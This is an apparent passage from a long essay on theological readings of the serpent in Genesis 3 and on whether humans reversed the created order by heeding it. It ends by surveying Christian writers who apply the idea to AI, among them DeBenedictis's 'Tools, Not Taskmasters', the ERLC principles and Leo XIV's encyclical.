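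He isn't troubled that the serpent talks, either. Biblical poets often give creation a voice, as when the heavens declare God's glory in Psalm 19. In Proverbs 8, Wisdom is a woman who calls out to passers-by, and he takes her to represent creation's capacity to reveal God. The serpent was one more creature through which God might have taught people something. It raised good questions about the tree, and the couple could have pursued them with God, who would return to the garden in the cool of the day.

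The tree too was good. Ansell suggests that it was God's own tree, that the ban may have been temporary, and that God might one day have shared wisdom with the couple over a meal from it. He compares Joseph, whose master in Egypt entrusts him with everything except his wife (Genesis 39). Joseph refuses her, and later, at the right time, he receives a wife from another household. Her father has almost the same name as Joseph's master. The comparison is ingenious, but few readers will think it settles whether the ban in Eden was temporary.

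In Ansell's view, the couple went wrong by treating the serpent as "an autonomous source of revelation", a voice they could follow without regard to what God had already told them. Talking with it broke no covenant, and trusting it was not in itself wrong. But he holds that people must always hear creation's voice in the light of God's. The serpent's observations were true as far as they went, but they came from a limited creature, and they misled the couple once the couple cut them off from God's word. Ansell calls the serpent "the first victim of human evil" because the couple made it a deceiver in this way.

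He finds the same pattern in idolatry generally. People give some part of creation the final say over what is good. The thing they were supposed to rule then gains power over them and begins to make them in its image. His examples include the fertility religions of ancient Canaan, militarism, nationalism, consumerism and scientism. He insists that these are more than the sum of the people who serve them, though none is a person. He even explains Satan as a part of creation that grew more hostile as human sin increased.

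His best illustration is the bronze snake in Numbers 21, which God tells Moses to make so that Israelites with snakebites can look at it and live. Centuries later, their descendants are burning incense to it, and King Hezekiah smashes it (2 Kings 18:4). A piece of bronze can't be malicious, but worshippers still turned this gift from God into a rival to him. The example is also useful to writers who call AI an idol, because people made the bronze snake, unlike the serpent in Eden, which God made.

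Ansell says less about why the power lasts. The likely reason is that the couple could reject the serpent's advice when it conflicted with God's word, but once they treated the serpent's word as final, they had nothing left to correct it with. Nationalism works in much the same way. Someone who thinks a policy is right because it serves the nation can still argue about whether it does. But he can't object that it sacrifices too much for the nation, because he has made the nation's interest his standard for judging any sacrifice.

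The rule about hearing a creature in the light of God's word applies at every rank, so the serpent's low rank may not make the couple's offence any worse. Paul tells the Galatians to reject even an angel who preaches a different gospel (1:8). Bray (1991), in *The Significance of God's Image in Man*, places angels above humans in the created order, but infers that people should respect and not obey them in such a case. Rank matters more to the result, because people who trust a superior creature too much exaggerate an authority it may really have, while people who put that trust in something under their own rule reverse an authority that God gave them.

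Ansell does not recommend that people stop listening to creatures. He looks forward to a time when the serpent is back in its place, again the wisest of the wild animals. He points out that Jesus tells his disciples to be as wise as serpents (Matthew 10:16).

### Testing it against Genesis

The chapter gives some support to the first part of Ansell's case. God questions the man and the woman but not the serpent, which Ansell takes as a sign that the serpent had no evil motive to uncover. That is possible, but God may also have already heard enough to judge it.

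The vocabulary is less favourable than Ansell suggests. He concedes that the adjective is clearly negative twice in Job. A noun from the same Hebrew root appears in Exodus 21:14, which concerns a man who kills his neighbour by treachery. This matters because Ansell wants readers to interpret Genesis within the first five books of the Bible, which include Exodus. The word can describe a wise counsellor or a schemer, so readers have to judge from the serpent's conduct which it is.

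The serpent's conduct does not look innocent. God had warned that anyone who ate from the tree would die, and the serpent says they won't. Ansell defends this remark by arguing that the fruit wasn't poisonous and that death came from breaking the covenant. By death he means losing the life that goes with keeping faith with God. But the woman needed to know what would happen if she ate the fruit while God forbade it, and the serpent was wrong about that even by Ansell's definition. It also tells her that God has a hidden reason for the ban. It might have said all this in good faith, but it was contradicting God before anyone had sinned.

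The order of events is also a problem for Ansell. The woman says that the serpent deceived her and that she ate. If the serpent became a deceiver only because the couple disobeyed, and they disobeyed by eating, then its deception came too late to affect what she did. Ansell warns against relying entirely on her account, since by then she is fallen and passing the blame. However, God curses the serpent "because you have done this", which suggests that it had done something. In a footnote, Ansell says that grasping at the fruit symbolises how the couple were already relating to the serpent, so turning to the serpent and taking the fruit are two aspects of a single act. This makes his account consistent, but it also moves the decisive event from what the couple did to an attitude that the narrator never describes.

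Genesis gives still less support to the claim that the creature gained power to rule. After God passes sentence, snakes and people are enemies and the ground grows thorns. Humans have more trouble governing the earth, but they don't become subject to its creatures. Genesis comes closest to this idea in the next chapter, where God warns Cain that sin is crouching at his door and "desires to have you, but you must rule over it" (4:7). Ansell cites this image, in which something like a wild animal may master a human who fails to master it, but the animal represents sin rather than an actual creature.

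The idea that obeying a creature gives it power therefore comes mainly from Ansell's view of idolatry, which he considers arguably the central Old Testament category for understanding evil. He can fairly apply this view to Genesis because he reads the Bible as a whole. Someone reading Genesis 3 alone would probably conclude only that the humans misplaced their trust.

### Images and idols

Ansell also links Genesis to idolatry through the image of God. The Hebrew word for "image" in Genesis 1:26, *tselem*, can also mean an idol elsewhere in the Old Testament. In the ancient world an idol made a god present, much as humans were supposed to represent the true God. He concludes that humanity is already God's image on earth, so people who bow to an idol dishonour themselves as well as God.

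Bray looked for evidence that the writers of Genesis intended this contrast and found none. Scholars usually cite the commandment against making idols in Exodus 20:4, but its vocabulary differs from that of Genesis 1:26. It also doesn't base the ban on humanity's creation in God's image, as one would expect if the two passages were directly connected. Bray concludes that no exegetical evidence compels us to think the Genesis passages were part of a campaign against idols. He also reports general agreement that dominion is an attribute of the image rather than part of its essence, which counts against the functional view.

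Bray's conclusion is about how the passages came to be written, and on Ansell's canonical approach that doesn't settle what they mean. Someone who reads the whole Bible can still notice that humans and idols share a name, and may learn something from it, but can't present the shared name as the purpose of Genesis 1. Bray also thinks Genesis 1:26 has closer links with the story in Genesis 3 than with the rest of the priestly writing to which scholars assign it, which would support connecting human dominion to the serpent.

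Some interpreters explain the creature's power by saying that people come to resemble it. Gladd, in the Credo Magazine essay, argues that Adam and Eve began to change into the serpent's image because they trusted it in God's place, and that their descendants show its traits. He sees the first sign of this when God questions them and they shift the blame and won't answer truthfully, trying to deceive as the serpent did. This would explain how one act could have lasting effects, since people who resemble the serpent don't need further instructions from it.

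Their answers are poor evidence of this. The man says that the woman gave him the fruit, and she did. The woman says that the serpent deceived her, and Paul agrees (2 Corinthians 11:3). Both answers are evasive, and the man's is ungracious, but both are true. Bray adds that the Old Testament never suggests that the image of God diminished after the Fall, and that modern scholars take Genesis 9:6 to show that humans kept it. Gladd could reply that people can bear both God's image and a family likeness to the serpent, but Genesis never mentions a likeness to the serpent.

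### Bonhoeffer on rulers who are ruled

The German theologian Dietrich Bonhoeffer reached a similar conclusion without relying on the serpent. He lectured on the opening chapters of Genesis in Berlin in the winter of 1932–33 and published the lectures as *Creation and Fall*. In a passage included in *becoming estranged from the earth* (Goroncy, 2010), he says of human dominion, "We do not rule; instead we are ruled." In his view, people imagine that they govern the world but are its prisoners. He sees technology, which looks like the best proof of their mastery, as the power with which the earth takes hold of people and masters them.

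Bonhoeffer blames this on people who do not know the world as God's creation and who seize a dominion they should accept as his gift. "There is no dominion without serving God", he writes, and whoever loses one loses the other. This fits the picture of humans as deputies, because a deputy who leaves the king's service has no authority of his own. The autonomy reading and the inversion reading might also both be true, since people who set themselves up as masters of the earth cut themselves off from God, the only source of their authority over it.

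But the subjection Bonhoeffer describes begins without anyone heeding a creature. Ansell's couple trust a voice they should have checked, whereas Bonhoeffer's people need trust only themselves. For example, planners who want to go where they like might rebuild a town around the car, and thirty years later the residents can't buy milk without one.

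## Do other accounts of the serpent and the sin undermine this reading?

Interpreters have challenged both the claim that the serpent was a creature humans were meant to rule and the claim that Adam and Eve sinned by obeying it. If the serpent was an angel, God had not put it under human rule. And if the couple sinned by making themselves the judges of good and evil, perhaps they obeyed nobody.

### An ordinary animal

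The main evidence that the serpent is an animal is still the narrator's comparison in 3:1. Schaser, in *The Snake in the Garden*, notes that God makes the same comparison when he curses the serpent in 3:14. In *Is Genesis 3 a Fall Story?* (1994), the Old Testament scholar Terence Fretheim adds that the narrator never mentions a supernatural being or calls the serpent evil, and that the woman shows no fear or surprise when it talks to her. The serpent's cleverness doesn't rule out its being an animal, since Proverbs calls ants and lizards wise (30:24-28).

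The serpent's speech is harder to explain. Farrugia, in *How did the serpent of Eden become Satan?*, lists four suggestions from Ephrem, a fourth-century Syriac writer. Adam may have understood the serpent's own way of communicating, Satan may have spoken through it, the serpent may have thought of the question and received the power to ask it, or Satan may have got God to lend it speech for a while. Ephrem was much surer about rank, holding that the serpent was cleverer only than the animals Adam governed and that Adam was infinitely more cunning. Ephrem's serpent suits the inversion reading very well, because it had neither authority over the couple nor any advantage in intelligence.

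The rabbis of the Talmud connect the serpent with dominion more directly than any verse in Genesis does. In *Sanhedrin*, a tractate of the Babylonian Talmud, one teacher holds that God did not allow Adam to eat meat (folio 59b). An objector argues that the grant of rule over fish, birds and "every living creature that moveth upon the earth" (1:28) must have allowed Adam to eat them. The reply is that God meant the animals to work for Adam. The rabbis then suggest work that fish and birds could do, such as a fish helping a goat to pull a wagon, or geese threshing corn.

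They say the creature that moves on the earth is the serpent. Rabbi Simeon ben Manassia laments "the loss of a great servant". He says that if God had not cursed the serpent, every Israelite would have had two serpents, one to send north and one to send south for jewels and pearls. A serpent would also have moved earth for the garden with a thong fastened under its tail.

Simeon regrets the lost labour, but he doesn't accuse Adam of serving his own servant. Another version of the saying, in New Light Congregation's *The Fall of the Serpent* (2023), comes closer to a story of inversion. There the serpent plans to kill Adam, marry Eve and become king of the whole world. God answers each ambition with a matching punishment, so the serpent that wanted to be king becomes the most cursed of the animals. These rabbis do find that the serpent tried to overturn the created order, but God defeats it,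 whereas Calvin complains that the humans made themselves subject to the serpent.

### An animal that Satan used

Christians have traditionally held that a real snake was in the garden and that Satan spoke through it. SharperIron's *Snake or Seraph?*, by the Baptist pastor Robert Gonzales, gives the usual reasons. The serpent seems to have a malicious intelligence behind it, and Revelation 12:9 calls Satan "that ancient serpent." Schaser replies that the Bible nowhere states that the serpent was Satan. He is strictly right, but Revelation comes close, and most Christians have reasonably taken its phrase as a reference to Eden.

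Interpreters who put Satan in the garden also have to explain how he had already gone bad. Ansell finds that none of the passages Christians cite for an earlier fall of Satan describes one. Isaiah 14 and Ezekiel 28 mock human kings, and Luke 10:18 and Revelation 12:9 concern Satan's defeat in human history. This leaves his presence in Eden unexplained but doesn't rule it out. Gonzales notes that some theologians date Satan's fall to about the time of the human fall, which fits God's verdict that everything he had made was very good (Genesis 1:31).

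If Satan used a snake, Adam and Eve's mistake looks different depending on whether we consider what they believed or what was happening. Severian of Gabala, a preacher active around 400, thought the devil chose the snake because Adam had a high opinion of it. According to Farrugia, Severian expected Adam to take its speech for mimicry, like a parrot's, though he admitted that Scripture never says the devil spoke through the serpent. On this account, the couple believed they were listening to an animal they ruled. A colonel who takes orders from a private disgraces his rank even if the private is secretly passing on the enemy's instructions, but the private doesn't command the regiment. Likewise, if anyone gained power over Adam and Eve, it was Satan, whom they had not been told to rule.

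### A heavenly being

Gonzales reads "the serpent" as a title for Satan, like "the dragon," and thinks the being in Eden was probably a seraph, one of the winged attendants at God's throne in Isaiah 6. He first argues from grammar, in the second part of the article at SharperIron, that Hebrew can compare a thing with a group it doesn't belong to. The psalmist, for example, claims more understanding than all his teachers (Psalm 119:99) without being one of them. The serpent could therefore be shrewder than all the wild animals without being an animal.

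The curse supports him on this point, though he doesn't mention it. God curses the serpent "above all livestock" with the same construction (3:14), and no one takes the serpent to be livestock. But this shows only that the grammar leaves the question open. The rest of the curse, about crawling and eating dust, suggests a snake. Gonzales reads these phrases as metaphors for defeat, like the dust that a king's enemies lick in Psalm 72. Another of his examples, Micah 7:17, counts against him, because the nations there lick dust "like a serpent", an insult that depends on what people thought real snakes did.

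Gonzales also argues from the definite article, since the narrator introduces "the serpent", not "a serpent", as if Israelites already knew of it. He concedes that they may simply have known this story, but thinks they may also have known of serpent-like angels, because the word for seraph means a venomous snake elsewhere in the Old Testament. Karen Joines noticed that Isaiah's seraphim resemble the winged, crowned serpents beside Tutankhamun's throne. So Israelites could probably have imagined an angel in the form of a snake. But the word in Genesis 3 is *nahash*, the ordinary Hebrew word for a snake. Bar, in *Hebrew Word Study*, connects *nahash* with a root for shining, which would mean that Eve could have met a shining angel. The resemblance to words for shining and bronze is weak evidence, though, because the noun so regularly means a snake.

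Gonzales's remaining argument concerns the same behaviour that Kline and Beale call an inversion. The serpent acts as the humans' teacher and seems to understand good and evil, a gift that a woman in 2 Samuel 14:17 associates with the angel of God. Gonzales infers that the serpent must have ranked above the humans. His inference works only if creatures in the story keep to their proper places, which the inversion reading denies. The serpent may have taught the humans because it outranked them, but it may also have been a subordinate that overstepped while they failed to exercise their authority.

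The biblical scholar Michael Heiser reached a similar view by a different argument. In Gospel-Centered Discipleship's *What Eden Tells Us About Satan*, an extract from his 2020 book on demons, he argues that ancient readers knew animals didn't talk, so they would have understood a talking one as a sign of supernatural power or a divine presence. They would also have thought of Eden as God's temple, where his council of heavenly beings met. In 3:5 the serpent promises that the couple will be like *elohim*, which can mean "God" or "gods". Since God later says they have become "like one of us" (3:22), Heiser takes the word as a plural that refers to the council.

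If Eden was a temple where heavenly beings belonged, the serpent may have been one of them, which is awkward for readings in which Adam was the temple's guard and failed to keep out an intruder. But a heavenly council could have met in the garden without the serpent being a member. In Numbers 22, the prophet Balaam's donkey speaks because God opens her mouth, and she remains a donkey. The serpent's speech may likewise show that some higher power was at work without showing that the serpent was more than an animal.

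In Genesis 3 itself, the serpent looks most like an animal, though other parts of the Bible give some reason to think Satan was behind it.

If Gonzales or Heiser is right, the couple still trusted a creature over its Creator, so the charge of idolatry holds. But they would not have obeyed a creature ranked below them, because Psalm 8 places humans "a little lower than the angels".

### Whether angels were meant to serve Adam

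A defender can reply that God meant angels to be under humans too, since Hebrews 1:14 calls them ministering spirits sent to serve those who will inherit salvation. But people can serve someone without being under his command. A president's bodyguard serves him but may order him to lie on the floor. The angels in Hebrews likewise serve humans, but God sends them.

Paul tells the Corinthians that "we will judge angels" (1 Corinthians 6:3), which does imply authority, though in the future. Hebrews 2 likewise quotes Psalm 8 and applies its promise of human rule to "the world to come". Gonzales draws on these passages to theorize that a high-ranking angel learned that God intended humans, who began below the angels, to rule over them oneday. Out of pride and jealousy, the angel set out to ruin the humans. On this theory, the angel still ranked above Adam and Eve, so they were foolish to take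 his bad advice but did not reverse the order of authority by doing so.

The *Life of Adam and Eve*, an ancient retelling of uncertain date, makes Adam superior to Satan from the beginning. In the Latin version, Satan tells Adam that when God made Adam in his image, the archangel Michael ordered the angels to worship that image. Satan refused because Adam was younger and, in his view, inferior. God threw him out of heaven, and he deceived Eve in revenge. On this account, following Satan meant following someone who owed Adam honour. But Satan could owe Adam honour without owing him obedience, just as soldiers salute a visiting king who can't give them orders. Most Jews and Christians also don't regard the book as Scripture, so a canonical reading can't rest on it.

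In another scene from the same work, a wild beast attacks Adam's son Seth, and Eve reminds it that God made it subject to his image. The beast answers that she has herself to blame, because the animals changed when she ate from the forbidden tree. Human rule over animals has broken down, but the beast attributes this to Eve's eating from the tree and doesn't mention that she took the serpent's advice.

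Irenaeus, bishop of Lyons in the second century, offers the clearest support. In his *Demonstration of the Apostolic Preaching*, he says that God made Adam lord of the earth and, in secret, of the angels who served there. If so, a disobedient angel in Eden was one of Adam's subjects, and the inversion reading could accommodate Gonzales's seraph. But Adam can hardly have betrayed his office over the angels if it was kept secret from him.

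### Deciding good and evil

On the autonomy reading, the serpent's rank hardly matters, because the sin lies in what the couple claimed for themselves. When the woman sees that the tree is good for food (3:6), she judges it much as God judges his creation in chapter 1.

Defenders of this reading take the knowledge of good and evil, which the serpent promises (3:5) and God later confirms (3:22), to mean the right to judge between good and evil. That explains why God would guard it. 1 Kings 3:9 offers some support, since Solomon asks God for the ability to tell good from evil so that he can govern, and God is pleased. The ability was evidently worth having, and on this view Adam and Eve went wrong by taking it for themselves.

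The Old Testament scholar Walter Brueggemann, whose 1982 commentary Farrugia summarises, reads the chapter as a test of how far people may order their lives without regard to any limit. He thinks it may be aimed at kings such as David, who took another man's wife and arranged the husband's death. He treats the serpent as a device for moving the plot along. The Jewish writer Leon Kass goes further and reads it as the voice of human reason, which seems to come from outside us when it raises doubts. The biblical scholar Umberto Cassuto had earlier read the whole conversation as taking place in the woman's mind.

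If Kass or Cassuto is right, the inversion reading fails, because Adam and Eve had no creature to obey. But God sentences the serpent separately and speaks of its offspring, which would be strange if the serpent were only a train of thought. Fretheim also takes the serpent as a metaphor, for anything in creation that can present people with choices, but he thinks it is more than a symbol of an inner struggle.

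Fretheim doubts that the couple wanted autonomy either, since they don't storm heaven or declare their independence. They suspect that God has kept something from them, and instead of raising it with him they turn silently to the tree. He concludes that the basic sin was mistrust, and that disobedience and the desire to be like God were symptoms of it. His account is close to the charge of idolatry, since the couple turn from God to something God made. But Fretheim's serpent only presents possibilities and never becomes the couple's master.

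Augustine, the North African bishop whose account of the Fall has most influenced Western Christianity, traced the sin to pride. He argued that the promise of being like gods pleased Adam and Eve because they had already begun to look for satisfaction in themselves. If he is right, they did obey a creature they were meant to rule, but only after they had begun to turn away from God, so their willingness to listen to the serpent was a consequence of their fall as much as its cause.

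### A serpent that gives no orders

Whatever the serpent was, it gives no commands, and only God does so in the garden. Its first speech is a question or perhaps, as in Robert Alter's translation, the start of a sentence that the woman interrupts. Its second is a denial followed by a prediction. Fretheim stresses that it neither forces the woman nor offers her the fruit.

First Things' *The Serpent's Lie* (2013) offers a partial counterargument. The woman says that God forbade the tree in the middle of the garden, but in 2:9 the narrator places the tree of life there. The serpent therefore has to "instruct her how to disobey" by drawing her attention to the tree of knowledge. This is ingenious, although 2:9 may well mean that both trees stood in the middle. Instruction of this sort also isn't an order, just as diners who avoid the fish because a waiter says it's off aren't obeying him.

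God's charge confirms the difficulty for this reading, because it concerns his own command about the tree (3:11, 3:17). In 1 Kings 13, God forbids a prophet to eat or drink on a journey. An older prophet falsely tells him that an angel has brought new instructions, so he goes home with the man and has a meal. God condemns him for disobeying the command and eating where he had been told not to, and a lion kills him on the road. The charge is much the same as in Eden, although the prophet was misled by a colleague rather than an inferior.

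The defender therefore has to give up the ordinary sense of "obeyed" and say that the couple took the serpent's word over God's. That description is fair, but it leaves interpreters to infer the serpent's authority from the couple's conduct, because the serpent never claims any.

### Whether the serpent told the truth

The serpent may even have been right. The couple's eyes open, as it said they would, and God confirms that they have become like heavenly beings. God had warned that the man would die on the day he ate (2:17, in the more literal translations), but Adam lives to be 930. Fretheim reports that Barr, in his 1993 book on the garden of Eden, concluded that God had made an arbitrary rule and backed it with a threat to kill that he did nothing to carry out. Barr read the story as being about a lost chance of immortality rather than a fall into sin.

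R. W. L. Moberly, another Old Testament scholar, had already argued in a 1988 article that God's warning does come true if death includes a ruined kind of life, marked by shame, blame and estrangement. The serpent's words would then be accurate in one sense and deeply misleading in another. Barr replied in *Is God a liar?* (2006). In *Did the Interpreters Get it Right?* (2008), Moberly accepted Barr's point that "lie" is the wrong word for God's warning, but kept asking how to describe a warning that the story seems to leave unfulfilled.

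Their agreement about the word "lie" seems sensible, since a judge who threatens a prisoner with death and then commutes the sentence has not lied to him. Moberly's wider sense of death also suits the rest of the chapter, in which the couple hide from God and the man blames his wife, but the man had no obvious way of knowing that sense when he heard the warning. Barr's reading keeps the plain sense of "death" but makes God's threats unreliable. Working Preacher's *First Sunday in Lent (Year A)* calls both God's and the serpent's relation to the truth ambiguous, and concludes that neither is ultimately a liar.

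The inversion reading can still hold if the serpent told the truth. An adviser who is right still has no right to overrule a king, so the couple could have reversed the proper order even by acting on accurate information. But a truthful serpent makes the reading less attractive. If the serpent was right and God's threat was empty, the humans' offence was to believe the better-informed speaker, and a defender of the reading has to explain why they should have kept to their rank instead.

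### Children in charge

Irenaeus thought Adam and Eve were still children. In the *Demonstration*, the angels on earth were already fully grown, but Adam, their lord, was small and had to grow up, and the deceiver easily misled him. This makes the inversion unusually believable, because Adam rules a subordinate who has more experience, as when a boy inherits a throne and his ministers run the country. Adam's youth also reduces his guilt, since a child king who listens to a wily minister deserves more pity than blame.

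Some modern interpreters go further and describe the Fall as an advance. In their view, humans had to leave God's parental control to become fully human, and they suffered as a result. Fretheim says this positive view is as old as Irenaeus, but the comparison is misleading. Irenaeus thought humans needed to grow up, but he regarded their disobedience as a disaster in that process.

Fretheim's objections count against both versions. The man names the animals and greets the woman in sophisticated language, and God expects him to understand a prohibition, so he doesn't seem much like a child. And if eating the fruit was a healthy step towards adulthood, the punishments in 3:14-19 are far out of proportion. A parent might be sorry to see a child leave home, but that kind of sorrow wouldn't explain why God curses the ground. This second objection is less forceful against Irenaeus because he thinks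 the disobedience was wrong.

### Reaching up and ending below

The autonomy and inversion readings can describe the same act. The serpent offers the woman a place like God's and tells her that God withholds knowledge to protect his position. When she acts on this, she reaches for independence by following an animal's account of God.

Augustine made a version of this connection. In *The City of God* he wrote that humans became less by craving to be more. In *On the Trinity* he explained that they wanted to be under nobody, as God is, and were thrust down from their middle rank to the things that beasts enjoy. He quoted Psalm 49, in which people without understanding are like the animals. This comes very near to saying that the humans reached for God's place and ended up below an animal, though Augustine meant that proud people live like beasts, not that they take direction from one.

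God also humbles the serpent within a few verses, which limits how far below it the couple can have ended up. Fretheim grants that some interpreters describe humans as reaching up only to fall down, unable to handle what they have become, but he prefers to say that they fell "out" with God, with each other and with the garden. His phrase fits the rest of the chapter better than the idea of humans under the serpent's rule.

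Imagining two changes to the story helps separate the charges. If the serpent had never spoken and the woman had eaten simply because the fruit looked good, she would still have broken God's command and judged good and evil for herself. The autonomy reading would apply almost unchanged, but the inversion reading would no longer apply. If the serpent had instead urged the couple to leave the tree alone, and they had done so only because it told them to, an animal would have been directing its rulers, but God would have had no reason to expel them.

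The inversion reading therefore works best as an explanation of how Adam and Eve came to disobey, and perhaps of why their disobedience was so shameful. It is a poor replacement for the charge God brings against them. Someone who accepts it only as an explanation of the disobedience need not reject Augustine on pride or Fretheim on mistrust.

The two readings still have different lessons. The main lesson of the autonomy reading is to avoid overreach by accepting limits and distrusting one's own judgment, while that of the inversion reading is to avoid submission by using the judgment that one's office requires. On both readings people should listen to God, but God has not told most people which job to take or whom to marry. Someone who has learned from Eden only to distrust himself may let whoever sounds most confident decide such questions, which is roughly what Calvin thought Adam and Eve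 had done.

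## Who has applied this reading to artificial intelligence, and what do they claim?

Several religious writers have used parts of the inversion reading to warn about AI. Some bring in the serpent, others warn that technology must not take over the rule God gave to humans, and others compare AI with the idols mocked in the Psalms. But it is hard to find a writer who uses the whole reading, from the serpent's low rank to the charge that people who take direction from AI overturn the created order.

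*Tools, Not Taskmasters*, an online essay by Miles DeBenedictis (pastormiles), comes closest to making the whole argument. It is pastoral writing for a general Christian audience, and DeBenedictis also builds AI products.

### A pastor's test for AI

DeBenedictis starts from Psalm 8 and the grant of dominion in Genesis 1:28. In his view, authority runs "from God, through humanity, to creation". He places tools at the bottom of this order, where a plow helps people cultivate the earth and a good AI system helps them research and build things. He also points out that the grant covers fish, birds and livestock but not other humans, so anyone who treats people as units to manage is corrupting dominion.

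DeBenedictis finds the reversal of this order in Isaiah 14, where a speaker whom Christians have traditionally called Lucifer says "I will" five times and ends by promising to be like the Most High. He reads this as a plan to seize the authority God had delegated to humans and use it to rule them. He thinks people carry on the same project whenever they use created things, including technology, to accumulate power over others. He therefore asks of any use of AI whether it helps people exercise dominion over creation or hands dominion over people to a system or whoever controls it.

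DeBenedictis doesn't think AI is the devil. He believes it has no soul, consciousness or will, and that a demon can no more possess it than possess a spreadsheet. But he thinks a surveillance system can do what Lucifer wanted to do, whatever its designers intended, and he calls such a system "Luciferian by function". One reader disagreed in the comments, predicting that a demon will one day speak through a machine, like the image in Revelation 13 that comes to life and demands worship. DeBenedictis cites the same chapter as a picture of total control. An advantage of his test is that people can apply it without first settling what is going on inside the machine.

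He sorts uses of AI into three kinds. In what he calls creative extension, a pastor researches a sermon, a small business owner builds tools she couldn't otherwise afford, or a developer writes code that would once have taken a team of ten. He approves of these uses. In surveillance and scoring, systems track people, score their compliance and decide what they may access, until "the system becomes the authority". In labor extraction, owners replace workers and keep the gains. He admits most real cases are mixed. A single hospital system might help a doctor diagnose faster and also rank patients for treatment by their predicted value to society.

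Labor extraction fits poorly with the other two because it need not reverse the order of humans and tools. A mill owner who replaces his weavers with power looms may wrong the weavers, but he hasn't put them under a loom's authority. DeBenedictis can consistently condemn this, since he holds that God never gave people dominion over each other. But the charge differs from the one against Adam and Eve, who on the inversion reading submitted to an animal rather than to its owner.

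The test largely misses voluntary deference. Suppose a woman asks a chatbot whether to leave her husband and does what it suggests. She chose to ask, and nobody is scoring her or taking her job. Of the three kinds of use, hers looks most like the pastor's research for his sermon, yet it is also the closest to Eden, where nobody forces the woman and she acts on what she has heard. DeBenedictis could reply that dominion has passed to the system because it made a decision that belonged to her, which seems a fair extension of his view. But then whether the program was a tool or a taskmaster would depend on what she did with its answer, whereas he tells readers to look at what the system is doing to her.

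### What the serpent does in the essay

DeBenedictis mentions the serpent only briefly. He says it first redirected the couple's trust away from God and "toward a false promise of autonomous sovereignty", and that their subjugation began there. He thus combines the autonomy reading with the claim that Adam and Eve came under someone else's power. He doesn't argue that they sinned by heeding an inferior, which would fit awkwardly with his view that angels, including the devil, rank above humans. He thinks Lucifer rebelled because God meant humans to have authority over angels despite their lower rank. As an example of this authority, he cites Luke 10, where seventy followers of Jesus return amazed that demons submit to them.

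On this account, people who follow the devil surrender an authority that God gave them, or was going to give them, over a creature higher than they are. DeBenedictis sees AI, by contrast, as lower than humans, an impressive "symbol shuffler" that does not understand what it produces. He bases this ranking on Genesis 1 and his fear of its reversal on Isaiah. The inversion reading connects the ranking and the reversal through the serpent's place among the animals, but his argument does not use that connection.

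Isaiah 14 is also weak support for this argument because, as Ansell points out, the passage mocks a human king, whom verse 4 identifies as the king of Babylon. That reading would help DeBenedictis in one way. A tyrant who crushed the nations is a good model for the owners and operators he worries about, and he could make that comparison without Lucifer. But it would move his argument further from the Eden story, because the king's subjects did not choose to follow him on the basis of his advice.

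DeBenedictis also uses Genesis 3 to explain why people misuse tools. Like Ansell, he believes that God would eventually have let humans eat from the tree of knowledge. In his view, humans who took the fruit too early kept their ability to make good things but spoiled their reasons for making them. He traces the results through the next chapter, where Cain murders his brother and builds a city, and Cain's descendants invent musical instruments and metalworking. He takes the metalwork to mean weapons, although Genesis mentions only tools.

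In this account, the Fall is a cause of bad technology, and the serpent needn't resemble AI. Someone could accept it and still see nothing wrong with taking a chatbot's advice, provided the people who built the chatbot had decent motives. DeBenedictis drafted the essay with AI writing tools he had made, and he says the ideas, arguments and theological positions are his own. That is a good example of what he means by a tool in human hands, though readers can't verify his claim.

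### Dominion as a limit and as a license

A group of American evangelicals had already used the idea of human dominion to set limits on AI in 2019. ERLC's *Artificial Intelligence* (2019) is a statement of principles from the Ethics and Religious Liberty Commission, the Southern Baptists' public-policy body. According to Christianity Today (2019), specialists in business, public policy, technology, ethics and biblical theology wrote its twelve articles of affirmations and denials. More than 65 evangelical leaders signed it. In a passage quoted in WORLD's *Evangelical leaders speak out on AI*, they say that nobody should use technology to "usurp or subvert the dominion and stewardship" that God entrusted to humanity alone.

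The inversion reading requires two claims that the signers make. They count technology as part of creation, though Genesis doesn't explicitly include it in its list of what humans are to rule. And they say that God gave dominion only to humans, so a system can't acquire it by being good at making decisions. They also refuse to assign technology human worth or moral agency.

But a usurper takes power from someone who wants to keep it, and on the inversion reading Adam and Eve gave theirs away. The signers are also thinking of people who use technology to subvert dominion, so the offender is human. The denial would clearly cover a government that let software run its citizens' lives against their will. It is less clear that it would cover a man who willingly lets an app run his own life, because he would have to be usurping his own dominion.

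The signers don't object to AI advice as such. Religion News Service's *Evangelicals issue principles on benefits, challenges of artificial intelligence* (2019) quotes them as affirming its use "to inform and aid human reasoning". A signer could therefore ask a chatbot for advice without contradicting the statement. Anyone who wants to use the statement to warn against repeating Adam and Eve's obedience to the serpent has to explain how being informed by a system differs from being ruled by it.

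Other Christians treat dominion as a reason to use AI more. DeBenedictis quotes one who urges believers to "Take Dominion over AI" and use it for the glory of God. Theopolis Institute's *Artificial Intelligence in the City of God* describes AI as a divine gift for "our work to fill and subdue", a phrase from God's blessing in Genesis 1:28. On this view, a Christian who refuses AI may be neglecting the office that, in the inversion reading, Adam and Eve betrayed.

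The two camps agree that AI belongs under human rule but disagree about how easily it stays there. The Theopolis piece itself identifies the difficulty, that AI goes beyond ordinary tools by automating judgment. A farmer with a plow still has to decide which field to work. If software tells him what to plant, where and when, he may get a better harvest, and he still owns the farm, but he has stopped doing some of the work that made him its manager. The size of the harvest doesn't show whether he has taken dominion over AI or handed some of his own to it.

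DeBenedictis agrees with the optimists that the gospel has always spread through new technology, and that AI might translate Scripture into every language. But he says five to seven companies control the leading AI models and can build their own assumptions into them. He describes AI as "already in someone's hand", unlike a hammer that anyone can pick up. This is a good reply to people who think that using AI puts them in charge of it. It also shifts the concern once more from AI itself to the companies that own it.

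### Leo XIV on delegated decisions

Pope Leo XIV is more concerned than the evangelical signers with what happens when people leave decisions to AI. In May 2026, he addressed AI at length in *Magnifica Humanitas* (Leo XIV, 2026), an encyclical, or formal letter of papal teaching. He presented it in person, and Palladium's *The Rival Theologies of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that Chris Olah, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, sat beside him.

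Leo frames the letter with two biblical building projects. In Genesis 11, people try to build a tower that reaches heaven and make a name for themselves, and end up scattered and unable to understand one another. In the book of Nehemiah, families returning from exile each rebuild a section of Jerusalem's wall. Leo asks readers to choose Nehemiah's way over Babel's. Babel stands for a project that leaves out God and sacrifices human dignity to efficiency. This is much closer to the autonomy reading of Eden than to the inversion reading, because the builders overreach but don't obey something they were meant to rule.

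According to Palladium, Leo's encyclical presents the "Promethean temptation" as an echo of the serpent's promise in Eden that Eve would be like God. Both concern rising to God's level, so the comparison would not make Leo a supporter of the inversion reading. Leo contrasts "Promethean dreams" with grace. He thinks people can become more than human through a relationship with God, but not by making themselves more self-sufficient.

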